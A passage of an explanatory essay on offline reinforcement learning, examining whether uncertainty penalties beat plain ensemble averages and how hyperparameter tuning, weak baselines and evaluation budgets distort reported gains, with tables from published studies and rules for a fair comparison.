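If a safeguard already supplies the caution, a penalised score should have a larger advantage over a plain average when the safeguard is removed. Researchers can test this by running both methods with and without the safeguard.

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward-model experiments come close to this test because they include two KL weights. In the ensemble that shared one pretrained model, the lower confidence bound had a small advantage over the mean, and halving the weight roughly doubled it, as the explanation predicts. But in the ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, the lower confidence bound was behind the mean, and halving the weight widened the gap.

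The largest test of this kind comes from Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They built 64 versions of SAC, an online algorithm, by combining three sets of options:

- no pessimism about values, the minimum of two critics, or one of two methods that adjust the amount of pessimism during training
- no change to the critic network, layer normalisation, spectral normalisation (which limits how sharply a layer can respond to its input), or weight decay (which keeps the weights small)
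- no help with continued learning, periodic resets of the whole network, or one of two milder measures

They ran every version ten times on each of 14 simulated robot tasks, at two training intensities. Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation and resets reduced overestimation more than the pessimistic methods did, although only the pessimistic methods were designed to do so. When an agent already had one of the network changes or learning aids, adding pessimism tended to lower its performance. On two hard tasks with a simulated dog, the choice of pessimistic method hardly mattered once the agent had both layer normalisation and resets.

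These results support half of the explanation, that other safeguards can make pessimism unnecessary. They give less support to the other half, that pessimism helps when those safeguards are absent. Dropping pessimism helped most when other safeguards were present, as predicted, but it generally helped simpler agents too. On a task where a four-legged robot runs, taking the minimum hurt the basic agent, although the explanation predicts that it should have helped. Adding other safeguards removed the harm. On a hopping task, the minimum hurt with or without the safeguards. In these cases the minimum seems to have been too pessimistic from the start.

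Some results went the other way. Nauman and colleagues describe the minimum as effective for locomotion in one of their two benchmarks, though it did significant harm in the other, which tests object manipulation. TOP, one of the adaptive methods, also did well in the first benchmark. It switches between the mean and the minimum during training, depending on which earns more reward.

Tests that remove layer normalisation are hard to interpret because removing it changes more than the amount of caution. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) added layer normalisation to a standard algorithm on 57 Atari games, and performance improved across the benchmark. The paper suggests that the networks may have become easier to train. An agent without layer normalisation may therefore do badly for reasons that no penalty could fix.

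SAC also learns online in these experiments, so it can correct its overestimates by trying the actions. An offline test with FQL would be more informative. Park and colleagues compared the mean with the minimum, but they tuned the imitation term separately for each rule, so their comparison doesn't show how the minimum and the imitation term interact. Running both rules at the same series of imitation strengths, down to zero, would show whether the minimum becomes useful as the imitation term weakens.

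## Are the reported gains and failures products of tuning?

Tuning alone can produce a gain of a few points for pessimism, but not the largest reported gains. Researchers usually choose the penalty weight by trying several values, and picking the best of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. Tuning can also hide a real benefit, for example when one penalty weight has to be used for very different tasks.

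### The best of five equally good settings

Suppose a plain average truly scores 70 on some task, and so does a penalised method at each of five penalty weights. Every measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher tests the average once, tests all five penalty weights and reports the best of them. The highest of five such errors is 1.16 standard deviations above zero on average, so the expected gain is

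1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 points

even though the penalty does nothing. The penalised method also comes out ahead five times in six, because each of the six scores is equally likely to be the highest. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the researcher doing the choosing.

Testing on more tasks doesn't remove the bias if the researcher picks λ separately for each one. Over 12 tasks, the average gain would still be 3.5 points, but its standard error would be only about 1 point, so the gain would look highly significant. Picking a single λ by its average over all 12 tasks cuts the bias from 3.5 points to about 1. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes it.

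Lu and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues tried MOPO with penalty weights of 1 and 5 in each environment. The reported runs had an average standard deviation of 11 points. If Yu and colleagues picked the better weight using the same six runs they reported, that choice would inflate MOPO's score by about 2.5 points. MOPO beat the unpenalised MBPO by 13 points on average, so this bias would explain only a small part of its lead. A bias of this size also can't explain a gain of about 100 points, like SAC-N's on hopper-medium.

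The noise matters a great deal for smaller differences. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small environments to establish their true ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the rankings were wrong in 54% of the simulated papers for CliffWorld and 47% for Acrobot. With 30 runs, the figures were still 14% and 22%, but errors almost disappeared with 100.

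### Trying policies in the real environment

Tuning is also a problem in offline RL because testing five settings usually means running five policies in the real environment, which offline RL is meant to avoid. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that comparisons should state how many policies the user can test, which they call the online evaluation budget. The next table uses published results from NeoRL's hopper task to give the expected best score when the user tests a given number of randomly chosen policies.

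| Method | Settings tried | 1 policy | 3 policies | 8 policies | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

A typical paper would report only the last column, where CQL is well ahead. But imitation is the better choice for someone who can test at most four policies. CQL also had ten times as many settings to choose from. MOPO had as many settings as CQL, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain its poor result, although a different range might have helped. On another robot task, MOPO overtook two rival methods only after it was tested with twice as many settings as they were.

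One round of tuning provides enough data to calculate the expected best score. Let the N settings have scores v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_N. If the user draws b of them at random, allowing repeats, the expected best score is

sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ]

where the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the best of the b draws. Suppose a penalised method scores 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 at five penalty weights, while a plain average always scores 65. The penalised method's expected score is 60 with one draw and 68 with two, so the average is better for someone who can test only one policy and worse for someone who can test two.

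Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own experiments on energy management, finance and an industrial simulation, and gave every method the same number of hyperparameter settings. Imitation was again competitive with the offline RL methods when the budget was small.

### Baselines that are too weak

A weak baseline can exaggerate a gain, just as extra tuning can. If researchers compare a penalised ensemble only with a single model, they attribute the gain from averaging to the penalty. That comparison would have led to this error in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs.

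A baseline can also be weak because nobody has tuned it. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) retuned TD3+BC, a standard baseline that adds an imitation term to TD3. They then built an improved version, ReBRAC, with deeper networks, layer normalisation and a few other common changes. For the main results, they chose settings on four random seeds and tested them on ten new ones. The next table comes from a smaller comparison on four new seeds.

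| Version | Running robots | Ant mazes | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, original settings | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 |
| TD3+BC, retuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 |
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| ReBRAC, no value penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| ReBRAC, no layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| ReBRAC, no imitation term | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On the running robots, retuning closed about half the gap between TD3+BC and ReBRAC. In the mazes, it closed only about a sixth.

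The value penalty is a form of pessimism, although it doesn't use disagreement between models. It changes the training target to

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²]

where â′ is the action recorded in the next state, so the target falls as the policy's action moves away from the recorded one. Tuning picked a non-zero β₂ on 34 of 36 datasets, yet removing the penalty lowered the overall average only from 72.2 to 71.5. Even if the penalty made no difference at all, a search over four or five values that included zero would pick a non-zero one on about 29 of the 36. The chosen settings alone would therefore make the penalty look much more important than it is. All these versions take the lower of two value estimates in their targets, though, so the table doesn't test a plain average of the networks.

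ReBRAC came fairly close to the penalised ensembles with far fewer networks. It averaged 81.2 on the running robots, compared with 85.2 for EDAC, and 76.8 in the mazes, compared with 80.5 for MSG with 64 networks. Tarasov and colleagues took the ensembles' scores from earlier papers and warn that such scores could be lower under their own procedure. EDAC and SAC-N scored zero on the medium and large mazes, despite doing well on the running robots.

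### One method, one range of settings

Researchers who choose a new range of penalty weights for every task are in effect proposing a new method for each. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings. They find that in many offline RL papers, researchers train several policies and select one by testing them in the target environment, without stating a limit on the number of tests.

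Their alternative counts every test. For each method and dataset, they train 20 policies with randomly drawn settings, then repeat the following procedure 500 times:

1. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random.
2. Treat them as the arms of a bandit, where each pull runs one policy for one episode.
3. Use an upper confidence bound to decide which policy to run next.
4. After each pull, record the true average score of the policy that looks best so far.

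No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best method at one or more budgets on five of them, and IQL, which learns without evaluating unrecorded actions, was the best on four. On every dataset other than those of running robots, three pessimistic methods that use world models, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, ranked sixth or lower out of ten and did not beat imitation at any budget. The papers that introduced these methods tested them mainly on simulated running robots.

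The penalty may not have caused this failure. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's world model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, the combination beat the older world-model methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. Earlier world-model methods also had an undisclosed advantage, because their code included the real environment's rule for when an episode ends.

Testing more policies sometimes made the choice worse. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. In a hypothetical example, policy A always scores 80, while three other policies each score 95 in 60% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 65. A tester who runs one episode of A and one of another policy picks the worse policy 60% of the time. If the tester runs one episode of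 each of the four policies, the chance of picking a worse policy than A rises to 94%.

If some online trials are available, the user may not need to choose one penalty weight in advance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies with different degrees of pessimism and switches between them according to the state during online training. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a fixed number of online interactions between choosing a policy and improving it.

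### Several penalties on four recommendation datasets

Researchers can also tune the form of the penalty. In *ROLeR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared several forms on two short-video datasets (KuaiRec and KuaiRand), a shopping dataset (Coat) and a music dataset (Yahoo). They tuned λ separately for each form. ROLeR predicts a user's reaction r to an item from the reactions of the most similar users. The penalty depends on the distance to those users, since a prediction from dissimilar users is less reliable.

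The table gives the total reward per session. MBPO and MOPO use an ordinary world model, and the last row shows a policy trained on the test environment's own rewards.

| Method | KuaiRec | KuaiRand | Coat | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO, no penalty | 12.0 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| MOPO, with penalty | 11.4 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| r − λ × smallest distance | 30.8 | 12.6 | 75.3 | 67.2 |
| r − λ × average distance | 31.6 | 10.7 | 75.1 | 66.2 |
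| r − λ × largest distance | 31.4 | 12.7 | 72.4 | 67.4 |
| Trained on test rewards | 36.7 | 14.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

The best of the three distances differed between datasets. The average distance ranked first on KuaiRec but last on KuaiRand and Yahoo, while the largest distance ranked first on those two and last on Coat. Multiplying the reward by one minus the distance scored higher than all three on the other three datasets, with 13.5, 76.2 and 68.4, but another form was best on KuaiRec, with 33.2. ROLeR's main results match the best form on each dataset, so picking the winner biases them somewhat upward.

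None of these forms has a version with λ = 0, so the comparison can't show whether ROLeR needs a penalty. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to better reward predictions. Comparing MBPO with MOPO comes closest to isolating the effect of a penalty, and their scores were nearly identical on three datasets and about one point apart on Yahoo.

### How a real benefit can disappear

Using one λ for every task avoids much of the selection bias but can make a useful penalty look useless. In MOPO, λ converts uncertainty about the next state and reward into units of reward. If one task's rewards are ten times another's and all else is equal, the first task needs a λ ten times as large for the same degree of pessimism. In NEUBAY, a λ of 0.2 nearly doubled the score on hopper-medium but hardly changed the average over the 12 running-robot datasets.

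Patterson and colleagues found a similar effect with a neural network agent in six small environments. The agent looked reliable when they tuned it for each environment. When they used the single setting that worked best across all six, it did worse than random behaviour in two of them. Both results are valid, but only the second indicates how the agent would do on a new task without further tuning.

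A benchmark may also leave little room for improvement. Tarasov and colleagues describe scores on D4RL's running robots as saturated, with no notable progress since SAC-N and EDAC. On the Yahoo dataset, MOPO scored only 3.4 points below the policy trained on the test rewards, so even a good penalty could not have added much.

An average score can hide the rare, severe failures that pessimism is meant to prevent. Suppose a method that averages its estimates scores 80 in 19 runs out of 20 and 0 in the other, while a method that penalises uncertainty always scores 75. Averaging has the higher mean score, 76, and a researcher who runs it five times has a 77% chance of never seeing it fail. The penalty is still the better choice for someone who can't tolerate a score of 0.

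In a real example from Patterson and colleagues, about 70% of one algorithm's runs on a simple balancing task scored around 20 and the rest around 250, so hardly any run scored near the mean. The best learning rate also depended on the goal. One rate gave the highest mean, a smaller one gave the best successful runs, and a larger one gave the fewest failures. A researcher who tunes λ for the highest mean may likewise reject the value that best prevents failures.

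### What a fair test would involve

A fair test of a penalty against a plain average would follow five rules:

1. **Equal ensembles.** Both rules use the same number of models, trained on the same data. Where the rule affects only the final choice, they can use the very same models.
2. **Equal tuning.** Both rules try the same number of settings. The plain average has no λ, so it can try more values of something else, such as the KL weight or the strength of imitation.
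3. **Zero in the grid.** The penalty weights include λ = 0. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) did this for MOPO on a simulated sepsis task, with values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If the best value is the largest one tried, the researcher extends the range, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises for any setting.
4. **New seeds for the final test.** Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend this because the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the two groups of seeds separate for the same reason.
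5. **Average and worst outcomes.** The researcher reports both, along with the expected score at several evaluation budgets.

Such a test requires 180 training runs per dataset if each of the two rules tries 20 settings on four seeds and then runs its best setting on ten new seeds. Even then, if individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the rules' average scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A gain of 3 points would be too small to confirm on one dataset, though 12 datasets would reduce the standard error to about 1.3. Detecting rare failures takes more runs. A failure that occurs in one run in twenty has only about a 40% chance of appearing in ten runs, but would almost certainly appear in a hundred. Patterson and colleagues limit the total by using few runs to choose a setting and many to test the one they chose.

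Comparing rules that act on the same trained model takes much less computation. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) used one posterior to compare choosing actions by the mean with choosing them by the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. The penalty improved the policy at all five sample sizes, but the gain shrank from 0.053 with the least data to 0.004 with the most. The penalty helped mainly by making the policy choose a poorly covered action less often. With the least data, the policy chose that action in 49% of test states without the penalty and 23% with it. With the most data, the figures were 2% and 0.1%, so there was little left for the penalty to correct.
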